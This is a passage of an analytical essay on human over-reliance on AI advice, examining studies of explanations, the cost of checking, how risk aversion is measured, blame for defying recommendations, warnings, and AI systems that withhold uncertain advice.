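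We would expect accuracy to stay stable here even if explanations increased over-reliance. The AI was right on roughly 70% of cases. Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Out of 100 cases, they gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, so accuracy rises by only two percentage points, which is hard to detect with 80 people in each condition. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect, even though people had accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

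The experiments by Kim and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fit this pattern. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mostly made people more likely to follow the AI in general.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave the probability that its answer was right. We can't tell from this comparison whether the explanation made people do worse than they would have done with the prediction alone, because the probability may have made them do better. In a revised version of their paper, the researchers report that differences in catching errors across the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and they dropped the phrase "Persuasion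 Paradox" from the title.

### Opposing effects on the same person

Explanations can give people reasons for both suspicion and trust, and the two may roughly cancel out. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects in one experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. About half also saw an explanation made with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each fact about the car, such as its age, raised or lowered the prediction.

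The AI was right only half the time, because the researchers had altered some of its input data to make it fail. They counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The first count is the stricter measure of over-reliance that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also uses.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The explanations raised the transparency ratings. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to find it more competent and more responsible, and people who rated it higher on competence and responsibility switched to its wrong answers more often. But among people who rated its competence and responsibility similarly, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude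 that transparency directly helps people scrutinize the AI, but also reduces scrutiny by encouraging misplaced trust and making people feel less responsible.

That account is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, but they could not assign people to trust the AI. Participants gave their ratings at the end, so following the AI may have raised their trust in it, rather than trust leading them to follow it. Someone who has just followed the AI several times has a reason to call it competent.

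The random assignment allows a simpler comparison, between everyone who saw explanations and everyone who didn't. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was 0.105. Given how much people varied, this corresponds to about 1.1 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. For helpful switches, the difference was less than a tenth of a switch per person. The explanations' overall effect was therefore small and uncertain, even though the links between people's ratings and their behaviour were much stronger.

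### How cheap it is to check

Whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes seems to depend a good deal on how much work it takes to check. After discouraging early results such as Bansal and colleagues', many researchers came to see over-reliance as a habit that explanations could not break. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued instead that people decide, often sensibly, whether checking is worth the effort.

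In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Hard mazes take a long time to solve alone, so people are tempted to accept the AI's answer. An explanation that made the answer quick to verify reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, compared with the prediction alone. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

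The argument can be put as a rough calculation. Checking is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its cost in time and effort:

believed chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check would expose the error × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

An explanation can change almost every term. It can make checking cheaper, or make an error easier to see. It can also make the AI seem more competent, which lowers the believed chance of an error and so reduces the reason to check. The figures below are invented, and assume that a mistake costs the person $1:

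| What the person sees | Believed chance of error | Chance that a check exposes it | Benefit of checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 20% | 50% | 10 cents | 8 cents | Yes |
| Persuasive explanation that is no help in checking | 10% | 50% | 5 cents | 8 cents | No |
| Equally persuasive explanation that is easy to check | 10% | 90% | 9 cents | 3 cents | Yes |

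With the prediction alone, this person catches half of the AI's mistakes. With the first explanation, she stops checking and catches none. The second explanation makes her just as trusting, but she catches 90% of the mistakes because checking takes so little effort. People don't calculate this before clicking a button, but they do notice whether a check will take two seconds or ten minutes.

Readers need to check the prediction itself, which can be much harder than checking the statements in its explanation. For example, an AI might predict that one of the students in Marusich and colleagues' experiment will pass because she studies for many hours, rarely misses class and has well-educated parents. A reader can confirm these three facts from the table within seconds without learning whether the student passed. Confirming them may even make the reader feel that she has checked the prediction.

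A route through a maze is different, because a route that doesn't reach the exit is wrong. The wrong answer about Brazil in Kim and colleagues' experiment was also easy to catch, because readers only had to compare two numbers on the screen. Most decisions about people are more like the student's case. For example, a judge can't use a list of the factors behind a "high risk" score to verify that the defendant will reoffend.

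Lane and colleagues' results fit this account. Their rationales increased compliance on subjective criteria, where an evaluator has no fact to look up, and made no detectable difference on objective ones. Among evaluators who saw advice to fail an entry on objective grounds, those who clicked around more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had seen a rationale. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to justify rejecting it. According to TECHNIS's abstract, the rationales suppressed useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

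How hard an explanation is to check also depends on what the reader knows. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports on a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, in which primary care doctors and laypeople looked at images of skin, and reports that explanations may have done more harm than good in some situations. A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check the border herself, but a layperson may not know what an irregular border looks like. Still, expertise does not always protect people, since Lane and colleagues' experts were as susceptible to written rationales as their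 volunteers.

Explanations are therefore most likely to reduce how often people follow wrong predictions when the explanation shows the error, the reader knows enough to recognise it, and checking the explanation is much quicker than solving the problem from scratch. They are most likely to make people follow wrong predictions more often when they argue fluently for a conclusion the reader can't test. When an explanation adds little to what people can already see, as the highlights did in the companion study, the average effect may be close to zero.

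The 2020 film-review experiment is probably closer to the last of these cases than its authors' interpretation suggests. Workers could see the full review, and they had to read it to check the prediction. The one-sided highlights did not make errors easier to find, but they were much less persuasive than a written argument. The companion study, which is the best available comparison, suggests that many workers who followed the AI's mistakes would have done the same with the prediction alone.

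## What risk aversion means and how it is measured

Schmidt and Biessmann estimated a single number from each worker's choices between a sure $0.25 and a lottery, and used it to decide who was risk averse. The number measures how a person gambles with small sums. It may or may not also reflect how that person handles an AI's advice.

### From gambles to a score

The gambling task and its formula came from Vives and FeldmanHall (2018), who had used them in *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior* to study why some people cooperate with strangers. The formula gives each option a subjective value, meaning what it is worth to one particular person:

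subjective value = (p − βA/2) × v^α

Here p is the chance of winning, v is the prize in dollars, and A is the share of the odds hidden on the screen. The person's attitude to risk is α, and her attitude to ambiguity is β.

If α is 1, a prize twice as large is worth twice as much to her, and she cares only about the average payoff. If α is below 1, doubling the prize less than doubles its worth, so a long shot at a big prize loses some of its appeal, and she is risk averse. Take a choice between a sure $0.25 and a 25% chance of $1.00, which also pays $0.25 on average:

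| α | Value of the sure $0.25 | Value of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25^0.5 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 1^0.5 = 0.25 | Takes the sure sum |
| 1 | 0.25^1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1^1 = 0.25 | Indifferent |
| 1.5 | 0.25^1.5 = 0.125 | 0.25 × 1^1.5 = 0.25 | Gambles |

When the screen hid some of the odds, the true chance of winning was always 50%. Suppose it hid half of them, so A is 0.5. A worker with a β of 0.4 would act as if her chance were only 40%, because 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5/2 = 0.4. With a β of −0.4 she would act as if it were 60%. A positive β therefore means ambiguity aversion.

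Real people are less consistent than this, so a second formula gives the probability that someone plays the lottery:

probability of playing = 1 / (1 + e^(γ × (value of sure sum − value of lottery)))

The third parameter, γ, measures how closely a worker's choices follow the values she places on the options. The worker with an α of 0.5 should refuse the lottery in the table. She plays it 8% of the time if her γ is 10, 38% of the time if it is 2, and half the time if it is 0. Schmidt and Biessmann looked for the α, β and γ that made each worker's actual choices most probable.

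The fitted formula predicted 83.5% of choices correctly, which the paper describes as extremely good. But many of the choices were easy. Almost anyone would give up $0.25 for a 75% chance of $6.25, so predicting that choice correctly reveals little about a person's exact α.

### What the cut at α = 1 throws away

Schmidt and Biessmann called workers risk tolerant if their α was above 1 and risk averse otherwise. For each lottery, a person would be indifferent at α = ln(1/p) / ln(v/0.25). This value is exactly 1 for the lottery in the table, which seems to be the only lottery near the cutoff. Across the odds and prizes in the experiment, the nearest values on either side are 0.61 (a 75% chance of $0.40) and 1.47 (a 50% chance of $0.40).

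So if workers saw every combination of odds and prizes, two perfectly consistent workers with α values of 0.7 and 1.4 would disagree on only one lottery with visible odds, the 25% chance of $1.00, yet the first would count as risk averse and the second as risk tolerant. Workers with α values of 0.95 and 0.15 would both count as risk averse, even though the first would take nine of the 15 lotteries and the second only two. The lotteries with hidden odds add some information, but with those it is harder to tell a low α from a high β.

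Splitting a scale into two groups also wastes data. If α follows a bell curve and the tendency to follow the AI changes steadily with it, a 60/40 split like this one loses about as much statistical power as discarding more than a third of the participants. Vives and FeldmanHall avoided this by using each person's α and β without splitting them into groups. They found that tolerance of ambiguity predicted cooperation and trust between people, but attitude to risk did not. They also tested the difference between these two effects directly.

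Some scores may be meaningless. When Vives and FeldmanHall ran the task on Mechanical Turk, with the same top prize of $6.25, they had to drop 30 of the 90 people with usable recordings because they could not estimate their attitudes to risk or ambiguity. Schmidt and Biessmann recruited from the same site and assigned all 248 of their workers to a risk group. Some of these workers were probably assigned more or less at random, though they may have paid more attention than those in the other study.

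### A judge who gambles with her savings

People use "risk averse" for several kinds of caution that α leaves out. One is loss aversion, where losing a sum hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. Researchers can measure it separately. The model in *Economic Decisions with Ambiguous Outcome Magnitudes Vary with Low and High Stakes* has one parameter for the curve that α describes and another, λ, for the extra weight of losses. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse a coin toss to win $12 or lose $10, since 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4, even if her α were 1.

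The 2020 lotteries could not measure this, because the worst outcome was winning nothing. We also cannot assume that people treat losses as they treat gains. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, participants were on average risk averse about gains and roughly risk neutral about losses.

Fear of blame also differs from risk aversion, because it depends on who will find out about a mistake. Some caution is a job requirement. A pharmacist who must query every unusual dose will do so however much risk she takes with her own money.

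A judge might detain defendants readily but put her own savings into speculative shares. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of reoffending if released, a new offence would do 100 units of harm, and detention does 20. The expected harm of release is 10, so a judge who weighed only these harms would release him. But suppose she would also suffer 150 units of harm from public criticism if he reoffended, and none for detaining someone harmless. The expected harm of release is then 10% of 250, or 25, so she detains him. Her decision looks very cautious but involves no risk aversion, because the calculation gives every unit of harm the same weight, without the curvature that α gives to the value of money.

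Other motives could produce the same decision. She might dislike acting on unknown odds, or the law might require her to put public safety first. Changing her circumstances could help show which motives matter. If she released more people when her name stayed off the ruling, fear of blame was part of the reason. If she released more once she had reliable figures on reoffending, ambiguity aversion was part of the reason. A lottery test would give her the same α each time and class her as risk tolerant, the less susceptible group in the 2020 results, even though she has a strong motive to accept a wrong "high risk" prediction.

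### How well measures of risk attitude hold up

The example of the judge would matter little if people who gamble with money also tended to take chances at work. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of assumption in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. Their 1,507 participants, aged 20 to 36, each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. In some, participants described their willingness to take risks, and in others they reported habits such as smoking and gambling. The rest were tasks, mostly played for money, and included several kinds of lottery.

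The tasks barely correlated with the self-descriptions (0.06 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or with one another (0.08). When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the result was close to what random ranking would have produced. Economists call this mismatch the "risk elicitation puzzle".

The self-descriptions and reported habits both reflected a general tendency to take risks. This tendency was very stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85, but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. Frey and colleagues also found narrower tendencies, including separate ones for financial risks and risks at work, so it would not be especially unusual for a judge to be cautious at work but take risks when investing.

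Eight years later, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 358 measures and 579,114 people for *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They found the same weakness in the tasks. Their reliability figure estimates how much of the difference between people is more than random error:

| Kind of measure | Agreement with others of its kind (Frey) | Six-month stability (Frey) | Agreement with others of its kind (Bagaïni) | Reliability (Bagaïni) |
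|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reported habits | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Tasks such as lotteries | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The average correlation across all the measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Noisy measurement can't fully explain these low correlations, because the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the measures capture the same thing.

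The best evidence for the 2020 score comes from studies of similar lotteries. Frey and colleagues found that different lottery tasks had something in common with each other, but not with other kinds of risk taking. In *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2024) gave people much the same task as Schmidt and Biessmann, with imaginary money, and repeated it nine months later. The share of risky options people chose correlated at 0.61 between the two occasions, well above what would be expected from the pooled figures.

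Xu and colleagues also asked the same people to imagine that a car accident had paralysed their legs. They could choose a treatment that was certain to help slightly or an experimental one that might help a lot or not at all. The correlation between risk taking with money and with treatments was about 0.34, so one accounted for roughly a ninth of the variation in the other, even though the two tasks had the same odds and layout and both asked people to choose for themselves. A doctor choosing for a patient, with an AI's recommendation on the screen, faces a decision that is less like a lottery than the treatment task was.

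None of this refutes the 2020 finding. Workers did the gambles just before they labelled the reviews, so changes over months don't matter here. Random errors in sorting people usually hide a real difference between groups rather than create one. But the finding could be wrong if whatever caused the sorting errors also affected how people used the AI.

Carelessness could make someone appear both risk averse and more influenced by the AI. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, concludes that researchers have mistaken random errors in gambling tasks for attitudes to risk. In the 2020 task, a risk-neutral person would take nine of the 15 lotteries with visible odds and be indifferent to a tenth. Someone clicking at random would take seven or eight on average, and so could pass for mildly risk averse. When labelling reviews, the same person would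 guess if she saw only the text and might copy the AI's answer if she saw it. If she did, her agreement with the AI would rise more than a careful reader's.

The γ in the formula is meant to account for random choices, but it can do so only roughly when each person makes a limited number of choices. Schmidt and Biessmann could have checked for carelessness by counting how often workers chose a gamble for $0.25 over a sure $0.25, which makes no sense at any α, but they don't report doing so. Skill with numbers is another possible explanation, since Frey and colleagues found that more numerate people took slightly more risks in lotteries, and such people may also be better at judging when to ignore a model.

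### Other studies of risk attitude and AI advice

Two later studies measured people's attitude to risk and asked about their use of algorithms. Neither found what the 2020 result would suggest, though neither repeated the 2020 experiment.

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 people in Britain to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home. Each person answered first, saw a model's advice if it differed from their answer, and could then change their answer. About half also chose who should select the information the model used. People who described themselves as greater risk takers were more likely to choose an algorithm, alone or with an expert, over an expert alone.

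This preference is separate from reliance on AI, since all participants got their advice from the same model whatever they chose. Neither risk taking nor loss aversion made a detectable difference to whether participants switched their answers. The estimate linked greater risk taking to more switching, the opposite of the 2020 pattern, but it was very imprecise. A one-point rise on the risk-taking scale could plausibly have done anything from cutting the odds of switching by 29% to doubling them. Kornowicz and Thommes also counted switches to right and wrong advice together, so the result concerns reliance in general, not over-reliance.

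Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) asked what people do *When algorithms and human experts contradict*. They showed 804 people with an interest in shares a page on which an algorithm advised buying a stock and human analysts advised selling it, or the reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they intended to follow each recommendation. Pal and colleagues split them at the middle of a two-question scale of willingness to take risks, and split them again by attitude to algorithms:

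| Intention to follow the algorithm | Less willing to take risks | More willing to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to algorithms | 3.09 | 2.74 |
| Favourable to algorithms | 4.24 | 4.98 |
| Everyone | 3.57 | 4.39 |

Overall, the risk takers were more willing to follow the algorithm, contrary to the 2020 result. Among people who disliked algorithms, however, the cautious ones were slightly more willing, as the 2020 result would suggest. Pal and colleagues tested this interaction between risk attitude and dislike of algorithms directly and found it statistically significant (p < 0.001).

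The implications for over-reliance are less clear. The risk takers were also more willing to follow the human analysts, who gave the opposite advice, though no one could act on both recommendations at once. They may have been more willing to act on any advice, since trading shares is itself risky. Participants made no decisions in the study, neither recommendation was right or wrong, and the explanations did not vary. The researchers also could not assign participants' attitudes toward algorithms or risk.

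A third experiment is relevant to loss aversion, a related idea. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) let 200 students choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment for them. The algorithm failed 30% of the time and the expert 40%. Half of the students had earned €5 and could lose €3, and the other half had earned €2 and could gain €3, so both groups could end with either €2 or €5. Of the students who could lose money, 23% chose the less reliable human expert, compared with 9% of those who could gain money (p = 0.007).

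Bizer and colleagues' result is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing money drove people towards algorithms. But they varied how they presented the choice and did not measure anyone's temperament. Their students also chose between an algorithm and another person, while the workers in the 2020 experiment chose between an algorithm and their own reading of a review. Someone who distrusts both algorithms and her own judgment could prefer an expert to an algorithm and still prefer the algorithm to herself.

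None of these studies compared how often risk-averse and risk-tolerant people follow wrong predictions with and without an explanation, so they don't provide independent support for the 2020 result. They also give some reason to doubt that risk-averse people generally rely on algorithms more than others do.

### Setting transparency by temperament

Schmidt and Biessmann proposed matching the level of transparency to each user's attitude to risk, but they did not test the proposal. A test would have required comparing a tailored system with one that treated all users alike.

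A proven difference between the groups would not be enough to justify tailoring the screen to each one. Tailoring is useful only if the best screen for one group is the wrong screen for the other. Suppose highlighted words help nobody, and make risk-averse people follow wrong predictions 20 percentage points more often and everyone else 10 points more often. The groups would differ, but the remedy would be to remove the highlights for everyone. In 2020, agreement with the AI rose in both risk groups, which gives little sign that they need different screens.

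It is also unclear whether risk-averse users should see more from the AI or less. Risk-averse workers followed the AI least when they saw nothing from it, but they seemed to follow it less with a confidence score than without one.

The benefit of testing people for risk aversion also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose, generously, that an explanation leads risk-tolerant people to make two more correct decisions in every 100 and risk-averse people to make two fewer, and that the groups are equally large. With a perfect test, a hospital could show explanations only to the risk-tolerant group, for an average gain of one correct decision per 100. If the test puts 30% of people in the wrong group, the gain falls to 0.4. That error rate is realistic. Given the six-month stability that Frey and colleagues found for tasks, about 35 people in 100 would switch groups on a retest if scores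 followed a bell curve and the cutoff were in the middle.

A system that worked this way would also treat users differently by gender and age, because men take more risks than women on average, and younger adults more than older ones, as Frey and colleagues note. If a hospital used bets of a few dollars to identify risk-averse doctors and withheld explanations from them, it would withhold them more often from women and older doctors.

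A designer who still wants to adapt the screen to the user can use better information than a lottery score. VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends measuring attitude to risk with more than one method, and with a task as close as possible to the actual decision. For a radiologist, the closest task is reading scans with the AI's advice, including some scans on which the AI is known to be wrong. That task would measure her over-reliance directly, so the designer would no longer need to know her attitude to risk.

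## Why a risk-averse person might follow an explained error

Suppose a worker earns the same bonus for every correct label, whether "positive" or "negative", and nothing for a wrong one. After reading a review, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is positive. She should answer "positive" however risk averse she is, because both answers offer the same bonus and "positive" is more likely to earn it. This makes the 2020 finding harder to explain, since risk aversion alone can't make anyone follow an AI.

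The general argument is short. Let q be the chance, in her opinion, that a label is right, and let u be the function that turns an outcome into its worth to her. Choosing the label has an expected utility of

q × u(right) + (1 − q) × u(wrong)

As long as she would rather be right than wrong, this rises with q, so she does best by picking the label with the higher q. The curve of u, which α describes, makes no difference to the choice. With a prize of $0.25, the formula from the gambling task gives these values:

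| α | Value of answering "positive" | Value of answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 | 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 |

Her attitude to ambiguity cancels out as well. If she is unsure of the odds, the formula subtracts βA/2 from her chance of winning, whichever label she chooses.

One option in the lotteries was a sure $0.25, but someone labelling a review has no sure option, since rejecting the AI's label is as much of a gamble as accepting it. If risk-averse people do follow wrong predictions more, either something makes the AI's label feel like the safe option, or the lottery score reflects some other trait. The fact that highlighted words draw a reader's attention isn't enough to explain this, because it could affect people with any attitude to risk.

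### Relief from doubt

An explanation might make a hesitant worker feel more certain. For example, she may be unsure how to classify a review that praises the acting but complains about the plot. If the AI labels it "positive" and highlights three cheerful words in the text, she may then feel sure that the review is positive.

If the explanation raises a risk-averse worker's estimate that the AI is right, she will follow it more often, but so will a risk-tolerant worker whose estimate rises by the same amount. A difference between the risk groups requires a further premise, such as that risk-averse people find doubt more unpleasant and are quicker to accept whatever ends it. That is plausible, but the lotteries did not measure it, because a person can dislike gambling at known odds without finding doubt unpleasant. Ambiguity aversion seems closer to this dislike of doubt, but it made no detectable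 difference in 2020.

If people follow explained errors because the explanation relieves their doubt, anything that restores the doubt should reduce over-reliance, especially among risk-averse people. The effect seemed weaker among workers who saw a confidence score, which would fit this account if the difference is real. Warnings are a better test, because a designer can add one without changing the AI's predictions.

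*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments of this kind by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. Participants played clinicians who decided whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with a 60/40 split in the same direction. In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

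With only two possible answers, a mistake on those ten samples meant giving the AI's wrong answer:

| Experiment | Mistakes when warned | Mistakes when not warned | Mistakes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% | 29% | not measured |
| 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | not measured |
| 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings seemed to work well in the first two experiments. The third experiment repeated the second with an added control group. This time, the warnings made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People without the AI almost never made these mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes in the other groups came from following the AI.

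The successful warnings probably did not work by making people think the AI was less reliable, either. At the end of the first experiment, participants who had seen no warning estimated on average that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time, when the true figure was 16.7%. They knew that it made a fair number of mistakes, though not which recommendations were wrong, and they still followed it more than the other participants did. In the second experiment, the warned group's estimate was 24.4% and the other group's was 20.5%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.117). Perhaps the warnings made people look harder at each sample without changing their opinion of the AI.

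Another group in the first experiment read the same fact framed positively, that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and made mistakes on 20% of the samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate over the accuracy rate, but the difference between these two groups was not significant either.

In a later phase of Vicente and Matute's third experiment, nobody had AI advice. On the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, people who had used the AI with a warning made mistakes 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used it without one and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's error, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the people who had never used the AI. This is the same faulty inference as in the 2020 split by attitude to risk. The warned and unwarned groups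 would have to differ significantly from each other to support that conclusion, and they did not.

Warnings take little effort to give, and in the first experiment they caused no detectable rise in mistakes on the samples where the AI was right. But most of those samples were so easy that hardly anyone would have got them wrong. Vicente and Matute did not show participants explanations or measure their attitudes to risk, so the results can help answer whether doubt reduces over-reliance, but not whether it does so more for risk-averse people.

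### When it costs more to be wrong alone

A doctor who harms a patient after overruling an alert has to answer questions that a doctor who followed the alert would not. If people expect worse personal consequences for a mistake made against the AI's advice than for one made in line with it, following the advice is safer for them, regardless of how accurate they think it is.

Economists have modelled this under the name of recommendation-dependent preferences. Take a judge who can detain or release a defendant. Detaining someone harmless costs 1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend costs 3. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that he will offend, after she has taken everything into account, including what the AI's recommendation tells her. Release has an expected cost of 3p and detention an expected cost of 1 − p, so release is better whenever p is below 1/4:

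threshold for release = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

Now suppose that the AI recommends detention, and that the judge expects an additional penalty of 2 if she releases him anyway and he offends. For her, the cost of that mistake is now 5:

threshold for release = 1 / (1 + 3 + 2) = 16.7%

A defendant whom she puts at 20% falls between the two thresholds:

| | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Decision |
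|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for defying the AI | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Release |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Detain |

Her opinion of the defendant is the same in both rows. The AI hasn't misled her, yet she detains a man she would have released if she had reached the same estimate without a recommendation. If the penalty affects only her own reputation, everyone else is worse off, because their expected loss is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

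A recommendation to release could distort her decisions the other way. If she expected a penalty of 2 for detaining a harmless person against the AI's advice, she would release anyone with up to a 50% chance of offending. That penalty is usually smaller in practice, because wrongful detentions are rarely discovered. So the pressure to comply should be stronger when the AI recommends the cautious option.

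The penalty could also come from the judge herself, rather than from an auditor or a newspaper. She might compare the outcome with what would have happened if she had followed the AI, and feel a loss in that comparison more keenly than a gain. If losses count double, as for the person with a λ of 2 who refused the coin toss, this has the same effect as adding a penalty of 3 to a wrongful release and 1 to a wrongful detention when she goes against the AI. The threshold for release becomes 1/7 when the AI recommends detention and 2/5 when it recommends release.

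These penalties matter most in difficult cases. A judge who is certain of the answer has no chance of being wrong, so the penalty doesn't affect her decision. When she is very unsure, avoiding the penalty can become her main consideration, in which case she ignores whatever she knows that the AI doesn't. A recommendation can even make decisions worse than they would be without one. The penalty can also improve decisions, for instance if the judge cares less than the court does about wrongful release and her fear of overruling the AI makes up for the difference.

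Nothing in this model involves risk aversion in the sense of the 2020 lotteries. But adding it produces just the kind of difference that Schmidt and Biessmann reported. Suppose that being right is worth $10 to a worker, being wrong along with the AI is worth $4, and being wrong alone is worth nothing. If q is the chance that the AI's label is right, she should follow the AI when

q × u(10) + (1 − q) × u(4) > (1 − q) × u(10) + q × u(0)

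Using the formula from the gambling task for u, this gives a different cutoff for each value of α:

| α | Follows the AI if its label is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (risk averse) | 27% |
| 1 (risk neutral) | 37.5% |
| 1.5 (risk tolerant) | 43% |

If the AI's label looks only 30% likely to be right, the risk-averse worker follows it and the other two don't. The earlier argument relied on there being only two outcomes, which made every answer a gamble between the same best and worst result. Now there are three outcomes, and following the AI rules out the worst of them.

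This is the only account of the three that predicts the finding from risk aversion itself. But it only works if being wrong alone is worse than being wrong along with the AI, and it's hard to see why that would have been true in the 2020 experiment. Schmidt and Biessmann describe no penalty for disagreeing with the AI, and the workers never learned which of their labels were right. A worker might have worried that someone would check her labels against the AI's and refuse to pay her, or she might have felt foolish about contradicting a computer. A judge would have much more to lose from being wrong alone, and the results on bail decisions in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* are consistent with judges facing such a risk.

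The account also concerns the prediction more than the explanation, because the judge faces a penalty for defying the AI's recommendation whether or not it comes with reasons. The model's results do not cover explanations, so extending it to them is an inference. An explanation could plausibly raise this penalty, because a critic can later point to the reasons the judge ignored. It could also raise her estimate of the danger. Suppose she puts the danger from a defendant at 15%, just below the threshold of 16.7%, so she would release him despite the AI's recommendation. If an explanation raises the penalty from 2 to 3, the threshold falls to 14.3% and she detains him. If the penalty stays at 2 but the explanation raises her estimate to 18%, she also detains him.

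A researcher could tell these two cases apart by asking the judge for her estimate, which would still be 15% in the first case and would have risen to 18% in the second. Keeping her decision anonymous would not tell them apart, because if anonymity removed the penalty, her threshold would return to 25% and she would release him in both cases.

An explanation could also make it easier for a judge to defend overruling the AI. If the AI's explanation for recommending detention is an old arrest, and the judge knows that the police arrested the wrong man, she can record this as a good reason for overruling it. With only a "high risk" label, she would have no stated reason to rebut.

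### Withholding doubtful recommendations

If blame for defying the AI causes the harm, the obvious remedy is for the AI to make fewer recommendations. Suppose it makes no recommendation for some defendants, and nobody blames the judge for her decisions in those cases. Her threshold for release goes back to 25%, so she releases the man whose risk she estimates at 20%, provided that the lack of a recommendation doesn't change her estimate.

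When the AI stays silent, the judge also loses the information its recommendation would have given her. This loss is smallest when the AI's estimate is near the tipping point, 25% in this example, because such an estimate gives little reason to prefer either decision. When the estimate is far from the tipping point, it is useful and the AI should give a recommendation. Under the model's assumptions, and if silence carries no penalty, some rule for staying silent always makes the judge's decisions at least as good on average as those of the judge alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. A designer could also have the AI keep giving recommendations but recommend detention less readily, since judges find that recommendation hardest to go against.

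The theorem doesn't specify where a designer should set the limits, which depend on how much the judge fears going against the AI's recommendation. If she has no such fear, hiding a risk score from her wastes information. She may also notice that the AI gives no recommendation for moderately dangerous defendants, and she will then soon treat the absence of one as a sign of moderate danger.

Withholding uncertain predictions would have made sense in the 2020 experiment, where seeing the AI's output appeared to make workers less accurate on the reviews the AI was less certain about. But it should help whenever people rely too much on doubtful predictions, whatever the reason. If a court withheld such predictions and decisions improved, it would have good reason to continue, but the improvement would be only weak evidence that fear of defying the AI had been the problem.

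An AI that sometimes stays silent may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants answered first, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four questions. These people had read beforehand that it would speak only when it judged its input to be useful, although in fact the researchers had picked the silent questions at random. On the last two questions everyone got advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it:

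| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 percentage points among people who thought they were skilled and fell by 5.3 points among the rest, though the fall was not significant by itself. Unlike Schmidt and Biessmann, the researchers tested the difference between these effects directly, and it was significant (p = 0.016). Among confident people whose first answer was wrong, those with the constant adviser became less willing to accept advice as the session went on, while those with the selective adviser did not.

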